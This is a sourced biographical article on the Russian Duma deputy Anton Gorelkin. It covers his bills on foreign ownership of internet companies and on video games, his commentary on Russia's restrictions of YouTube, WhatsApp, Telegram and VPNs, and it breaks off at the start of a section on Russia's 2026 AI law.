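# Anton Gorelkin: career in the Russian State Duma and public positions on technology and AI

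## From journalism in Kemerovo to the State Duma, 2000s to 2021

Anton Vadimovich Gorelkin is a Russian politician who has represented the ruling party, United Russia, in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, since 2016. He works mainly on the internet, the media and digital technology. On 13 October 2026, the Duma reappointed him first deputy chair of its committee on information policy, information technologies and communications (the "information policy committee"), the business daily Ведомости reported in *Горелкин переназначен первым зампредом комитета Госдумы по информполитике* (2026).

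### Press work and the regional administration

Gorelkin was born on 22 January 1982 in Kemerovo, the capital of a coal-mining region in south-western Siberia that Russians usually call Kuzbass. He studied at Kemerovo State University and at RANEPA, the presidential academy for public administration. Many Russian officials and politicians have studied at RANEPA, including Alexander Khinshtein and Sergey Boyarsky, who later chaired the information policy committee.

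In the early 2000s he worked as a journalist, including as the Kemerovo correspondent of the state news agency TASS, then called ITAR-TASS. One of his books is titled *Кузбасс строкой ИТАР-ТАСС* (roughly "Kuzbass in ITAR-TASS dispatches").

In 2011 Gorelkin left reporting to work in the administration of Kemerovo region. English-language biographies usually give his post there as deputy governor. A Russian region normally has several deputy governors, each with a portfolio, so the title does not necessarily mean he was second-in-command. The short biographies do not specify his portfolio.

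Gorelkin's first job in government was under Aman Tuleyev, who had run the region since 1997 and owed his position to the president as much as to local voters. When Tuleyev's term ran out in April 2015, Vladimir Putin named him acting head until the next election. Tuleyev replied, "It's a great honor to me. I serve Russia!", according to Interfax's *Tuleyev appointed acting head of Kemerovo region until elections* (2015).

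While working there he also published academic articles, most of them in the bulletin of Kemerovo State University. A 2014 article discussed how to choose indicators of sustainable development in the region and what experience there was of assessing it. Three more articles, all about young people, followed in 2015. In the first, Gorelkin treated youth as a participant in securing the sustainable development of Russian society and the country's national security. Another, written with Sergei Pfetzer and Aleksei Zelenin, examined how "provincial" youth, those outside the big cities, form their political outlook and what role information plays in forming their values.

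The article closest to his later work appeared in the journal *Innovative Science*. It examined the information space of Kemerovo region and the media that young people there preferred, and Gorelkin treated those preferences as a factor in designing a regional model of information security. In Russian official usage, "information security" covers the influence of content on its audience as well as the protection of computers and networks. What teenagers look at online can then count as a security matter, and an official who thinks so has a reason to regulate platforms as well as hackers. It would be a stretch to trace a decade of internet bills to one journal article, but Gorelkin was already concerned with young audiences and with information as a security matter before he entered parliament.

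### The elections of 2016 and 2021

Gorelkin has entered the Duma both through a party list and by winning a single-member district. Half of the Duma's 450 seats go to national party lists in proportion to each party's vote, and the other half go to the candidate with the most votes in each single-member district.

In September 2016 he ran on United Russia's list, and he took up his seat on 5 October. He has no personal vote share from that election because list voters choose a party. United Russia won 54.2% of the list vote nationwide and 343 seats in total, including those it won in districts. Another United Russia candidate, Tatyana Alekseyeva, won the Kemerovo district that year with 307,128 votes, or 71.19%.

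Alekseyeva's seat was open in 2021, and the party nominated Gorelkin for it. The district, then No. 101, takes in the northern half of the city of Kemerovo and the north of the region, including the towns of Yurga, Mariinsk and Anzhero-Sudzhensk. Voting ran from 17 to 19 September. Gorelkin won 240,687 votes, or 66.15%, against nine opponents. The runner-up, the Communist Yekaterina Gruntovaya, won 25,261 votes (6.94%), and no other candidate got more than 5.3%.

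Probably not much of this vote was for Gorelkin himself. He did about five percentage points worse than Alekseyeva, who had run in the same district with the same party's nomination, and both did far better than the party did nationally (49.8% of the list vote in 2021). The seat looks safe for any United Russia candidate, so the nomination is the step that matters. He held the district again in 2026.

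In March 2019, Gorelkin joined the Kemerovo headquarters of the All-Russia People's Front, a movement that Putin founded in 2011 to attract supporters from outside United Russia.

### How a bill becomes law

Under the Russian constitution, any single deputy can introduce a bill. The president, the government, members of the upper house and regional legislatures can too, and the two highest courts can do so on matters within their remit. A bill that changes taxes or costs the federal budget money needs a written opinion from the government before the Duma can take it up.

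The Duma Council, a steering body made up of the speaker, the deputy speakers and the leaders of the party groups (called factions), then assigns the bill to a responsible committee and schedules it. The Council can also make demands of a bill's sponsors. In January 2019 it wanted Andrey Klishas, a senator who had helped draft two bills against "fake news" and online insults to the state, to present them in person at first reading, with someone from the communications ministry also attending. Klishas refused, according to Meduza's *Duma deputies want the author of Russia’s latest draconian Internet legislation* (2019).

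Three readings follow:

1. At first reading deputies vote on the idea of the bill. The committee has by then studied the text and recommended that the chamber pass or reject it. Until this vote succeeds, the sponsor can still withdraw the bill.
2. Before second reading deputies, senators, the government and others with the right to introduce bills may submit amendments. The committee sorts these into tables, one of amendments it wants the chamber to adopt and another of those it wants rejected, and the chamber can vote on a whole table at once.
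3. At third reading the chamber votes on the finished text and can no longer amend it.

An ordinary law needs 226 votes, a majority of all 450 seats. It then goes to the Federation Council, the upper house. If the senators don't act within 14 days, most kinds of law count as approved. The president then has another 14 days to sign or veto the law. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the members of each house.

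In practice, the steps after second reading rarely change a bill. In July 2025, when a bill to fine people for searching for "extremist" material online had just passed its second reading, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) already gave the date it would take effect, assuming that the third reading and the upper house would rubber-stamp it. Anyone who wants to change a Russian bill therefore has to do so by second reading, and until then the committee largely controls the text.

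### What a committee's leadership can do

A committee's leaders can hurry a bill to the floor or delay it, and they can set up a working group with ministries and companies to rewrite it. They also oversee the sorting of amendments, which largely determines whether they pass when party discipline is strong. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, calls the committees the key link in legislative work, as Российская газета reported in *Госдума завершила работу по формированию своих комитетов* (2026).

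A first deputy chair shares in this, but many deputies hold the title. For the convocation (five-year term) that began in autumn 2026, the Duma appointed 80 first deputy chairs and 85 ordinary deputy chairs. Российская газета put the number of committees at 32. *Госдума избрала председателей комитетов*, a report by the Moscow city news agency Агентство «Москва», lists 34 and names a chair for each, so its figure is more likely to be correct. With either figure, committees average more than two first deputies each. The committee on international affairs has six.

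Parties control who gets these posts. Of the 34 chairs, United Russia holds 20, the Communists five, and three smaller parties three each. A faction may give deputy posts to no more than half of its members. On 24 September 2026, United Russia announced Sergey Boyarsky as its choice to chair the information policy committee (РИА Новости, *ЕР предложила Боярского на пост главы комитета по информполитике*, 2026), and the Duma elected him at its first sitting. The new office-holders can also lose their posts. Volodin warned them of this and proposed penalties, up to removal, for committee leaders whose work produces no results.

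Boyarsky's committee deals with areas including communications, the mass media and the protection of personal data. In autumn 2026, responsibility for artificial intelligence went to a new committee with its own chair. In an interview reported by Кондратьева (2026) in *В Госдуме сообщили о разделе сфер работы информационного и цифрового комитетов*, Boyarsky welcomed the division but expected the two committees' work to overlap.

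### One deputy among 450

An individual United Russia deputy has very little leverage and can't bargain by threatening to vote no. With the 343 seats it won in 2016, the party could lose 117 of its own deputies' votes and still pass an ordinary law without help from any other party. With the 324 it won in 2021, it could lose 98. Both totals also exceed the 300 votes that a constitutional amendment needs in the Duma, and Российская газета describes the party as holding a constitutional majority again after the 2026 election.

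For the same reason, roll calls reveal little about what any one member thinks. Britain sanctioned Gorelkin on 11 March 2022. The sanctions entry, which the Latvian data company Lursoft reproduces in *Anton Vadimovich GORELKIN*, cites his vote to ratify one of the two friendship treaties that Russia had just signed with the breakaway territories in eastern Ukraine. Hundreds of other deputies voted the same way.

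Bills are better evidence, since a lawmaker has to choose to sponsor them, but the idea may still have come from the Kremlin. Meduza's *The lawmaker behind some of Russia’s latest draconian legislation* (2019) paraphrases Klishas, the senator with the 2019 internet bills, as telling an interviewer that the ban on disrespecting the authorities online was his own initiative and that the Kremlin also supported it. Putin signed both bills that March. An outsider has no good way to tell whether a lawmaker came up with a bill and then won official support or was handed it by officials, and the sponsor has every reason to claim the former. The same problem applies to Gorelkin's bills. A bill that stalls, or that a ministry publicly attacks, is in some ways more informative than one that passes easily, because it at least shows that the sponsor did not have everyone's agreement beforehand.

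Gorelkin's election fund paid for a campaign interview that Бердникова published as *Борьба с мошенниками, высокие технологии и полезные дела* (2026). In it, he said that over his first two terms he had introduced 77 legislative initiatives and the committee had considered and revised 326 bills with his participation. He did not say how many of the 77 became law, or how many he introduced without co-sponsors.

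## Bills on foreign ownership, audience measurement and video games, 2019 to 2025

On 26 July 2019, Gorelkin introduced a bill to cap foreign ownership of "significant" internet resources at 20%. He was then an ordinary member of the information policy committee, which Leonid Levin chaired. Yandex, which runs Russia's largest search engine, had the most to lose. Its parent at the time was the Dutch company Yandex N.V., whose shares traded mostly on the US exchange Nasdaq.

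### How the 20% cap would have worked

A government commission would have chosen the significant resources from candidates put forward by Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator. Any website or program that could collect information about users in Russia was eligible. Roskomnadzor was supposed to consider how many users a resource had, how much data it held and how it might affect the development of Russia's digital infrastructure. Debevoise's *Significant Informational Resources* (2019), a law firm's summary of the bill, sets out what would have followed once an owner received notice that its resource was significant:

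1. Within two months, the owner had to send Roskomnadzor proof that it met the ownership rules. Only a Russian citizen or company could own the resource directly. Foreigners together could hold no more than 20% of that company, whether directly or through other firms.
2. Within three months, the owner had to have the resource's hardware in Russia.
3. After six months at the earliest, the commission could declare an owner in violation. Nobody could then advertise the resource, and the owner could not use it for targeted advertising to Russian consumers.

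Foreign shareholders above the cap would also have lost the voting rights on their excess shares. The commission could have allowed a larger foreign stake if an owner gave good reasons. Owners would have needed its consent to pass information about Russian users to foreigners.

Russia already applied the 20% limit to media companies, and a 2017 law had extended it to large online cinemas, again allowing a government commission to grant exceptions, according to Debevoise's *New Regulation of Online Cinemas in Russia* (2017). But those laws covered particular industries, while Gorelkin's bill let officials decide which companies it would apply to.

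In a Facebook post, Gorelkin said the aim was to "protect our digital sovereignty" (quoted in Cordell, 2019, *Yandex Proposes Sweeping Restructure to Allay Government Concerns*).

### What it would have meant for Yandex

Yandex would have failed the ownership test by a wide margin, because its Dutch parent owned 100% of its main Russian operating company. Read literally, the bill's voting penalty would have had little effect. The parent could have voted only a fifth of its shares, but the other four fifths would not have counted towards a quorum, and there was no other shareholder to outvote it. The advertising ban was the serious threat, because Yandex earned most of its money from advertising.

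Yandex's ownership can also be traced through its Dutch parent, Yandex N.V., to the investors behind it. The parent had two main classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public could buy, carried one vote each. Class B shares carried ten votes each, and most belonged to Arkady Volozh, the company's co-founder and chief executive. The first two columns below are based on the February 2019 share counts in Yandex's *Form 20-F*, its annual filing with the US securities regulator. The third recalculates the votes as if Volozh's Class B shares had converted to Class A shares, as they would have done automatically if he had died.

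| Shares | Part of all shares | Part of votes | Votes after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing Class A | 88.3% | 43.1% | 76.4% |
| Volozh's Class B | 9.9% | 48.4% | 8.6% |
| Other Class B | 1.7% | 8.5% | 15.1% |

Some of the Class A investors were Russian, since Yandex was also listed in Moscow. The exact foreign stake is hard to determine because a single American nominee held nearly all of these shares for the real owners. RFE/RL's *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure* reported that about 85% of the company's shares traded on Nasdaq. If foreigners owned all of those, they would have had to sell about 65% of the company to meet the cap.

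Officials worried about Yandex even though Russians controlled most of its votes, because that control depended heavily on one person, Volozh. If he had died, the investors with 43% of the votes would have had about 76%, as the last column shows.

### The market and the critics

Yandex's shares fell by more than 3% on 29 July, the first trading day after Gorelkin submitted the bill, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Shares Drop on Draft Foreign Ownership Law* (2019). They were up 4.3% the next day, after Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov said the bill needed reworking. Gorelkin called the bill "an invitation to discussion" in Interfax's *Sponsor of draft bill on significant IT companies ready to redraft it*, and said deputies could rewrite it completely at second reading.

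Yandex's shares fell much more sharply on 11 October, the day after the committee discussed the bill. Zelensky's *Russian lawmakers' talk of limiting foreign ownership in tech companies* (2019), published by Meduza, reported that the company lost roughly 18% of its value in Moscow, or about 100 billion rubles (almost $1.6 billion). Those figures imply that Yandex had been worth nearly $9 billion the day before, so a forced sale of 65% would have put close to $6 billion of shares on the market, which only Russians could buy. The bill may not explain the whole fall. In The Moscow Times' *Yandex Shares Plummet as Russia Considers Limits on Foreign Ownership* (2019), the market analyst Yevgeny Mironyuk also pointed to a possible leak of customer data from Yandex's payments business.

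Yelena Bunina, who ran Yandex's Russian business, called the bill discriminatory and argued that it would "shoot Russian tech companies in the foot". She and other industry representatives expected it to make attracting foreign capital harder. Levin, the committee chair, described the dispute as one between security and investment and postponed a decision until November.

The government was divided too. The Cabinet at first called the bill harmful while the Federation Council supported it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). By October, Roskomnadzor and the antimonopoly service backed the idea, but the communications ministry still refused to support it. A parliamentary source cited in Interfax's *Govt recommends restricting foreign participation in significant Internet resources* said the government would endorse the bill if the limit rose to 50% minus one voting share. The government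 also wanted more objective criteria for choosing the significant resources. In early November, bne IntelliNews' *Draft law limiting foreign ownership of Russian tech companies softened* (2019) reported a new cap of 49%.

This change mattered a great deal for Yandex. If the test applied to the Dutch parent's shareholders rather than to the parent itself, Yandex would have passed the government's version, because foreign investors held at most about 43% of the votes. It would have failed if Volozh had died.

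### The withdrawal

On 18 November 2019, Yandex announced a plan that dealt with this problem without an ownership cap. It would create a "Public Interest Foundation" that had no economic stake in the company but could stop any single investor from building up a stake of more than 10%, appoint two Yandex directors, and veto deals involving intellectual property or the transfer of Russian users' data. Yandex executives would hold three of the 11 seats on the foundation's board, and state-affiliated universities and business groups would fill the rest.

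Gorelkin withdrew the bill within hours. He called the plan a "win-win" for Yandex, its investors and national security, and insisted that the bill had never been about Yandex. He said he was withdrawing it for revision because there was no urgency, and was confident it would pass once he had finished it. Yandex's shares rose 7% in early trading that day.

The political analyst Tatiana Stanovaya (2019), in *Yandex Is Safe for Now, but Kremlin Compromise Is Fragile*, called the bill an ultimatum meant to force Yandex back into negotiations with the Kremlin. By her account, security officials wanted tighter control of the company, while German Gref, the head of the state bank Sberbank, and Alexei Kudrin, then head of the state audit office, argued for keeping it private. The foundation was the compromise, and Putin approved it personally.

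Much of this comes from unnamed sources, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, denied that the government had been involved in the decision. But Volozh said the company had discussed the plan with the Kremlin, and sources had told Ведомости in October that Gorelkin introduced the bill at the request of staff in the presidential administration. These accounts and the timing of the withdrawal make Stanovaya's reading more plausible than Gorelkin's claim that the bill was not about Yandex, but they do not show how much of the plan he knew about in July.

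Yandex shareholders approved the new structure in December 2019. In 2024 the Dutch parent sold its Russian business to a group of Russian investors, so Yandex, which had dominated the debate, no longer had the foreign ownership the bill was meant to limit.

### Online video and the audience meter

On 18 December 2020, Gorelkin submitted his next ownership bill, which covered only online video. It proposed the same 20% cap for companies that offer streaming services in Russia. In a blog post, he said the amendments would protect the Russian market from "the excessive influence of foreigners".

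Yandex objected again, this time because it owned the film and television service Kinopoisk. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the bill could worsen the investment climate. By then, 87% of Yandex's shares were publicly tradable. The 2017 law on online cinemas already contained a 20% limit, but it did not cover some streaming providers.

The proposal later changed to let video services with less than half of their audience in Russia open representative offices there. It was still awaiting consideration in early 2022, more than a year after Gorelkin introduced it, and its later progress is unclear.

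The plan for a single audience meter became law much faster. Gorelkin actively supported the plan, under which one organisation would measure the audience of the Runet, the part of the internet under Russian jurisdiction. It would combine figures for online media, video services, news aggregators and television channels. Advertisers use these figures to decide where to advertise and how much to pay.

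Parliament adopted the law in June 2021, and it took effect on 1 October. Roskomnadzor chose the research company Mediascope to measure audiences. By February 2022 a Roskomnadzor commission had agreed on a list of 79 sites, including YouTube and several Yandex services, according to ICT.Moscow's *Yandex and YouTube Included in the List of Sites for Cooperation* (2022). Cooperation was mandatory for 27 services, among them Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. Site owners could either install Mediascope's measuring tools or give the company enough data for its analysis.

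The list was out of date within five weeks, because Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The system remained in place, and fines for breaking the audience law followed on 17 February 2023 (Gorodissky & Partners, *Russia introduces fines for violating Internet Audience Research Law*, 2023).

Even with a single measuring company, someone who watches on a phone, a laptop and a television can easily be counted as three people. In December 2025 the digital development ministry proposed a unified user ID for all digital platforms so that each person would be counted once, according to www1.ru's *Ministry of Digital Development to create a unified user ID* (2025). Mediascope was still handling audience data then.

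### Promotion, sanctions and ROCIT

Alexander Khinshtein replaced Levin as chair of the committee in January 2020, two months after Gorelkin withdrew the first ownership bill. In May 2021, Morgan Lewis' *Non-Russian Online Businesses May Be Forced to Open Offices in Russia* described Khinshtein as the committee's head, and TASS's *Russian media watchdog will launch platform to exchange data* described Gorelkin as a member. Gorelkin became a deputy chair after the election that September.

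Britain sanctioned 386 Duma members, including Gorelkin, on 11 March 2022, imposing an asset freeze and a travel ban. The official ground for sanctioning him was his treaty vote, not his work on the committee.

In July 2023 ROCIT elected Gorelkin chair of its board. ROCIT is the oldest public organisation of the Runet and presents itself as a voice for Russian internet users.

### The video game bill

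On 12 December 2024, a group of deputies and senators led by Gorelkin submitted bill No. 795581-8, on the development and distribution of video games. Earlier that year, a law on creative industries had explicitly recognised game development as one, and the new bill would have given the industry its own rules.

WN Hub's *A bill is set to be introduced in the State Duma*, from a site that covers the games business, divides the text into three parts:

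- Games would have to carry labels describing their content.
- Players would have to identify themselves with a phone number. Russian mobile operators register numbers against identity documents, so this would tie a player's account to a real person.
- Developers could receive funding from sources that include the federal budget.

WN Hub's *A bill entitled "On the Development and Distribution of Video Games"* quotes the bill's explanatory note, which gives the official goal as "ensuring the psychological safety of citizens from the negative impact of video games". This goal came from a presidential instruction, so the sponsors were at least partly carrying out an order. The bill also fits Gorelkin's earlier interest in what young people see and do online, although the registration rule would have applied to players generally.

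Roman Lukyanov, managing partner of the law firm Semenov & Pevzner, saw no need for the bill. In WN Hub's *Contradicts the constitution and aims to restrict the industry* (2024), he argued that it was unconstitutional and pointed to its first article, which refers to restricting the industry to protect morality and citizens' rights.

In early December 2024, Putin picked Khinshtein to run the Kursk region. Boyarsky replaced him as committee chair, and Gorelkin moved up from deputy chair to first deputy chair. On 20 January 2025, the Duma set up an interagency working group on the game bill, with deputies and industry representatives among its members.

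Many companies tried to negotiate changes to the bill. More than 30 industry representatives met on 28 January to discuss it, and the publisher Buka submitted a list of amendments, according to WN Hub's *"BUKA" has prepared comments on the law regulating the Russian gaming industry* (2025). The trade associations APRIORI and AII, whose members include the internet company VK, worked with the telecoms operator MTS and a law firm on 40 pages of proposals. WN Hub's *Unrealistic Demands* reports that they wanted to change a significant portion of the requirements, several definitions and the title. In February Gorelkin conceded that some of the suggestions he had received deserved attention.

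A working group of the Duma's sports committee, whose responsibilities include competitive gaming, also took up the bill. *Shaping the Industry* (2025), an overview by the consultancy Kesarev, still described the legislation as forthcoming in September 2025, nine months after the bill was submitted. It is unclear whether the Duma has voted on it since.

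## The Telegram channel and commentary on messengers and platforms

In February 2025, Gorelkin used his Telegram channel to reply to the games industry's proposals. Telegram is a messaging app that also hosts public channels, whose posts anyone can follow. Its users include the Kremlin, the courts and the exiled opposition, according to *Telegram CEO vows to fight for app amid Russia pressure* (Sobhan, 2026).

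Gorelkin was posting on his Telegram channel by about October 2022. It is unclear when he opened it or how many subscribers it has had. News agencies reported many of his posts, so he reached people beyond his subscribers. The posts they reported were mostly about foreign platforms and their Russian rivals.

### How a post becomes news

News agencies usually take a sentence or two from a post, add Gorelkin's committee title and put his claim in the headline, as TASS did in *Blocking YouTube to trigger interest in circumvention mechanisms, says Russian lawmaker*. In the original post, he wrote, "We should give up YouTube, as any bad habit, gradually." He argued that a block would only teach people to get around blocks and would send viewers to Russian services that were probably not ready for them.

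Gorelkin's July 2025 post about WhatsApp was quoted much more widely. Interfax quoted it, and an Italian agency then quoted Interfax. The Russian-language broadcaster Current Time opened its article *Authorities allegedly preparing to expel WhatsApp & switch to national messenger Max* (2025) with the post, and a human rights organisation translated the article into English. Reuters described Gorelkin as a lawmaker "who regulates the IT sector" in *Russian lawmakers say 'security threat' WhatsApp should prepare to leave Russia* (2025). This overstates his power, because he helps to write the laws but Roskomnadzor enforces them.

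Readers can easily mistake a deputy's opinion for a government decision. Boyarsky, the committee's chair, complained about this in January 2026, when other deputies were telling the media that Russia might block Telegram and WhatsApp. He said that only Roskomnadzor could announce actual plans and called it "dubious" to use such a sensitive topic to get quoted more often, according to The Moscow Times' *State Duma Lawmaker Rebukes Colleagues for Fueling Telegram Ban Rumors* (2026). By that standard, none of Gorelkin's known statements on platforms in 2025 and 2026 was an official announcement, though he sometimes passed on what officials had decided or told him.

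### The post on the video game bill

In the February 2025 post, Gorelkin wrote that he had received "quite a lot" of letters about the bill, from players as well as companies. Besides Buka, MTS and the two trade associations, a third association, RVI, had sent the Duma its recommendations, according to WN Hub's *Deputy Gorelkin* (2025). He said he had studied the proposals carefully and would take them to the bill's working group. Two particularly interested him:

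- One would make player identification mandatory only on Russian platforms. Gorelkin said this would "end the discussion about the possible blocking of Steam and others like it". Steam is an American online games store, and players feared losing it if it did not follow the new rules.
- The other would give Russian games companies more benefits, including exemptions from certain taxes.

The first change would have left Russian platforms with an obligation that their foreign competitors did not have, though the tax breaks might have partly offset this. Neither would have given the associations the new definitions and title they wanted. WN Hub does not report that Gorelkin rejected any suggestions, so his position on the definitions and title is unclear.

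Gorelkin committed himself to very little by praising the two ideas, because the working group still had to discuss them. It planned to do so at an extended meeting at the end of the month, which company representatives could attend.

### YouTube, WhatsApp and Roblox in 2025

In June 2025, Gorelkin said that YouTube was "slowly starting to die technologically in Russia". Its traffic had fallen by about a third and was still falling, according to www1.ru's *It's starting to die technologically* (2025). He said Google would have to pay its Russian fines, return to the country and update its content delivery network, the servers that keep copies of videos close to viewers, to revive YouTube there. He called the decline an "unexpected gift" to Russian video sites.

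The fines were large, and Google's debt in Russia had passed 21.5 billion rubles by the end of February 2025. But the conditions Gorelkin gave for YouTube's recovery were his opinion, and he blamed only Google, which denied slowing the service down. In February 2026, Roskomnadzor removed YouTube's domain from its DNS servers, which devices use to find websites. An article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance says this effectively cut off a service whose traffic had already been throttled. YouTube kept declining, as Gorelkin had predicted, but ageing equipment was not the only reason.

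His best-known statement came on 18 July 2025, when he wrote that it was time for WhatsApp to prepare to leave the Russian market. The post partly described official policy. On Putin's orders, the government was compiling a list of software from "unfriendly" countries to restrict, and Putin had signed a law the month before on creating a state-backed messenger. Meduza's *Russian lawmaker says WhatsApp should ‘prepare to leave’ the country* (2025) reports that Gorelkin thought WhatsApp was "very likely" to end up on the list and called its replacement "obvious", meaning Max, which VK was developing.

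This was a bold forecast about the most popular messenger in the country. Gorelkin's own figures, in Adnkronos' *Russia* (2025), were that 68% of Russians used WhatsApp every day and 55% used Telegram. The restrictions nevertheless followed quickly:

- In August 2025, Roskomnadzor began limiting calls on both WhatsApp and Telegram.
- On 22 December, WhatsApp's traffic speed fell by 70–80%, and Roskomnadzor said it was ready to block the app completely, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian regulator warns it could fully block WhatsApp* (2025).
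- In February 2026, Russia blocked it.

Gorelkin therefore predicted the outcome correctly, although Roskomnadzor justified its threat by citing fraud, terrorism and WhatsApp's failure to follow Russian law, rather than the software list. He may have known what officials were planning, or he may have inferred it from signs that were clear by then.

In the same post he predicted that Telegram would probably stay off the list, especially if it complied with Russian law. Later events did not disprove this, because he was talking about one list and had attached a condition, but they would have surprised anyone who took the post as reassurance about Telegram.

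Gorelkin seems to have said little publicly about Roblox, an American platform on which players build and share games, although he was leading the video game bill when the regulator Roskomnadzor blocked the platform on 3 December 2025. Roskomnadzor accused Roblox of repeatedly spreading extremist material and "LGBT propaganda", according to Interfax's *Roblox blocked in Russia for disseminating prohibited materials* (2025). The authorities unblocked Roblox six months later, after the digital development ministry consulted its owners about protecting children. Interfax's *Access to Roblox unblocked in Russia* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that Roblox now fully complied with Russian law on user safety. Kremlin spokesman Peskov said the case showed that other services could return too, the Moscow television channel Москва 24 reported in June 2026.

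### The slowdown of Telegram and the move to Max

On 10 February 2026, Roskomnadzor confirmed that it was slowing Telegram down. It accused the company of persistently breaking Russian law and failing to protect users' data, according to Mediazona's *No country for Telegram* (2026). It later announced a full block from 1 April, Novaya Gazeta Europe reported in *Independence day* (2026).

The exiled outlet Vyorstka reported that the presidential administration told deputies and officials in about August 2025 to move their official channels to Max (cited in The Moscow Times, 2025). Many were slow to switch, and in October Telegram was still deputies' first choice when they reposted content across platforms.

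Gorelkin was posting on Max by 12 February 2026, two days after Roskomnadzor confirmed the slowdown. On 20 August the parliamentary newspaper Парламентская газета took a story about AI from his Max channel (*Депутат Горелкин*, 2026). It is unclear whether he also kept his Telegram channel going, though this would not have been unusual for a politician seeking re-election. In April the Central Election Commission confirmed that candidates could campaign on Telegram, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia allows Telegram campaigning for Duma elections despite platform's formal blocking* (2026).

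It is also unclear whether Gorelkin supported the slowdown once it began. Other deputies were openly unhappy. The Moscow Times' *State Duma Lawmakers Demand Clarity on Alleged Telegram Advertising Ban* (2026) reported that some demanded an explanation in March after the antimonopoly service suggested that advertising on Telegram was illegal. In Meduza's *Russian lawmakers say Telegram ban makes it harder to communicate with constituents* (2026), the Communist Vladimir Isakov said it had become harder to set up group chats with voters and share files. Andrei Kuznetsov, of the party A Just Russia, used Max but said neither it nor the other platforms he had tried could match Telegram's reach.

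### Google and VPNs in 2026

Andrey Svintsov, another member of the committee, had said on the radio that Russia could technically block Google but had little reason to. Gorelkin replied on Max on 12 February that there were "in fact no such plans" and that he had "specifically asked the regulators about it", TASS reported. This was the closest he came to announcing policy, since he was passing on an official answer. Russia does not appear to have blocked Google afterwards.

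He himself opposed a block because he thought it would disrupt Google's Android operating system, which he said ran on 60% of Russians' smartphones, and would be unlikely to make Google pay what it owed to Russian companies that had sued it. Cases were continuing in foreign courts, and he thought the parties could still settle if Russia left Google alone. If Russia did give up Google's services, he wanted it to do so gradually, with laws to ease the move to domestic products.

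In March he took a similar position on VPNs (virtual private networks), which route a user's connection through another server, often abroad. People in Russia use them to reach blocked sites, and companies use them to protect their data. Gorelkin said that nobody was discussing a complete ban, and that one would have "an extremely negative impact on the development of the digital economy", according to www1.ru's *VPN ban not planned* (2026). He added that Roskomnadzor would continue its "targeted work" against services that gave access to prohibited content.

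Within about a week, the authorities were planning much broader measures. Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, asked telecoms operators and platforms to act against VPN use. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that he wanted mobile operators to charge customers who used more than 15 gigabytes of international traffic a month, starting on 1 May. The Carnegie Endowment found that by May the authorities had also ordered operators to disable Apple ID payments, a popular way to buy VPNs, and had forced Russian companies to restrict access to their sites for VPN users.

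The traffic charge was never introduced. Meduza's *Russia says it won’t tax VPN traffic after all* (2026) reported that a deputy minister told the Duma in July that the government was not considering one. So Gorelkin was right that a total ban was not coming, at least in those months, but "targeted work" was a poor description of measures that affected ordinary customers. Valery Fadeev, who heads the presidential human rights council, went further and called a ban impossible. Meduza's *Russia’s presidential human rights council head says banning VPNs is impossible* (2026) reported his warning that trying to shut everything down could break the internet.

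Gorelkin's caution seems to depend on whether Russia has a substitute ready. He opposed a sudden block on YouTube when Russian video sites could not cope with the extra viewers. He defended business VPNs because "nothing better has been invented", and he wanted time to replace Google. He showed no such hesitation about WhatsApp, which he expected Max to replace.

### The arguments over the restrictions

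Supporters of the restrictions argue that Russia should not depend on companies that ignore its courts and regulators. They say that WhatsApp and Telegram refused to give law enforcement information about fraud, and Roskomnadzor says that terrorists used WhatsApp to organise attacks. Vyacheslav Petrov, a member of Gorelkin's committee, rejected the idea that Russia should stay on foreign platforms to make its case there. The Insider's *Theft, mistresses, and U.S. passports* quotes him comparing this to playing cards against a cheat with a marked deck.

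Press freedom and human rights groups think the real purpose of slowing Telegram is control. CPJ's *Russia's Telegram throttling another step toward total information control* (2026) describes the slowdown as part of a Kremlin campaign to limit access to independent information. In Amnesty International's *"Slowing Down" of Telegram Messaging App Another Blow for Freedom of Expression* (2026), regional director Marie Struthers said the slowdown had little to do with protecting people from crime or fraud. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, promised that the app would stand for "freedom and privacy" whatever the pressure.

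Much of the disagreement is about what compliance with Russian law involves. Roblox's return suggests that the authorities want compliance and will restore a service that offers it. But they had blocked Roblox partly over LGBT content, and the language-learning app Duolingo had earlier deleted references to "non-traditional sexual relations" after a warning from Roskomnadzor, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Russia blocks access to US children's gaming platform Roblox* (2025). Complying can therefore mean carrying out the censorship that critics object to. It can also mean assisting the surveillance they object to, since a messenger that hands over data on fraudsters can also hand over data on government critics. VK, as a Russian company, is much less able to refuse than Meta or Telegram.

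The security benefits are also in doubt. Konstantin Malofeev, founder of the conservative media outlet Tsargrad, said in June 2026 that slowing Telegram had not made Russia safer. He suspended his Max channel until the developers fixed the app's faults, according to Южный федеральный's *Константин Малофеев раскритиковал Max и призвал вернуть Telegram* (2026). He had earlier complained about notification failures, a serious problem for an app meant to carry emergency warnings.

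Some critics also question the lawmakers' motives. In 2026, The Insider alleged that most members of the information policy committee, including Gorelkin, had undisclosed business interests. The article did not link him to any rival of the foreign apps and includes no reply from him.

The block on Roblox cut off roughly 18 million monthly users in Russia, mostly children and teenagers, from their online communities and from items they had paid for, according to The Record's *Russian kids revolt as Kremlin bans Roblox, other popular apps*. Max had reached 77.5 million monthly users by February 2026, but many had little choice about using it. *Russia: Digital Iron Curtain Falls on Internet Freedom Protection Day* says that schools and universities had to move their communications to the app, and that the government threatened housing associations with heavy fines to make them switch. Some people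 reported that they could not get into the state services portal without installing Max.

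## Re-election in 2026 and positions on artificial intelligence

Russia's first law devoted to AI came from the government, not from Gorelkin or his committee. The Duma's website reported on 25 June 2026 that the government had introduced the bill, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko oversaw the work on it. It is unclear whether Gorelkin influenced the text. Deputies had little time to change it between passing the first reading on 7 July and the second and third on 8 July. Putin signed the law on 26 July.

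### What the AI law provides

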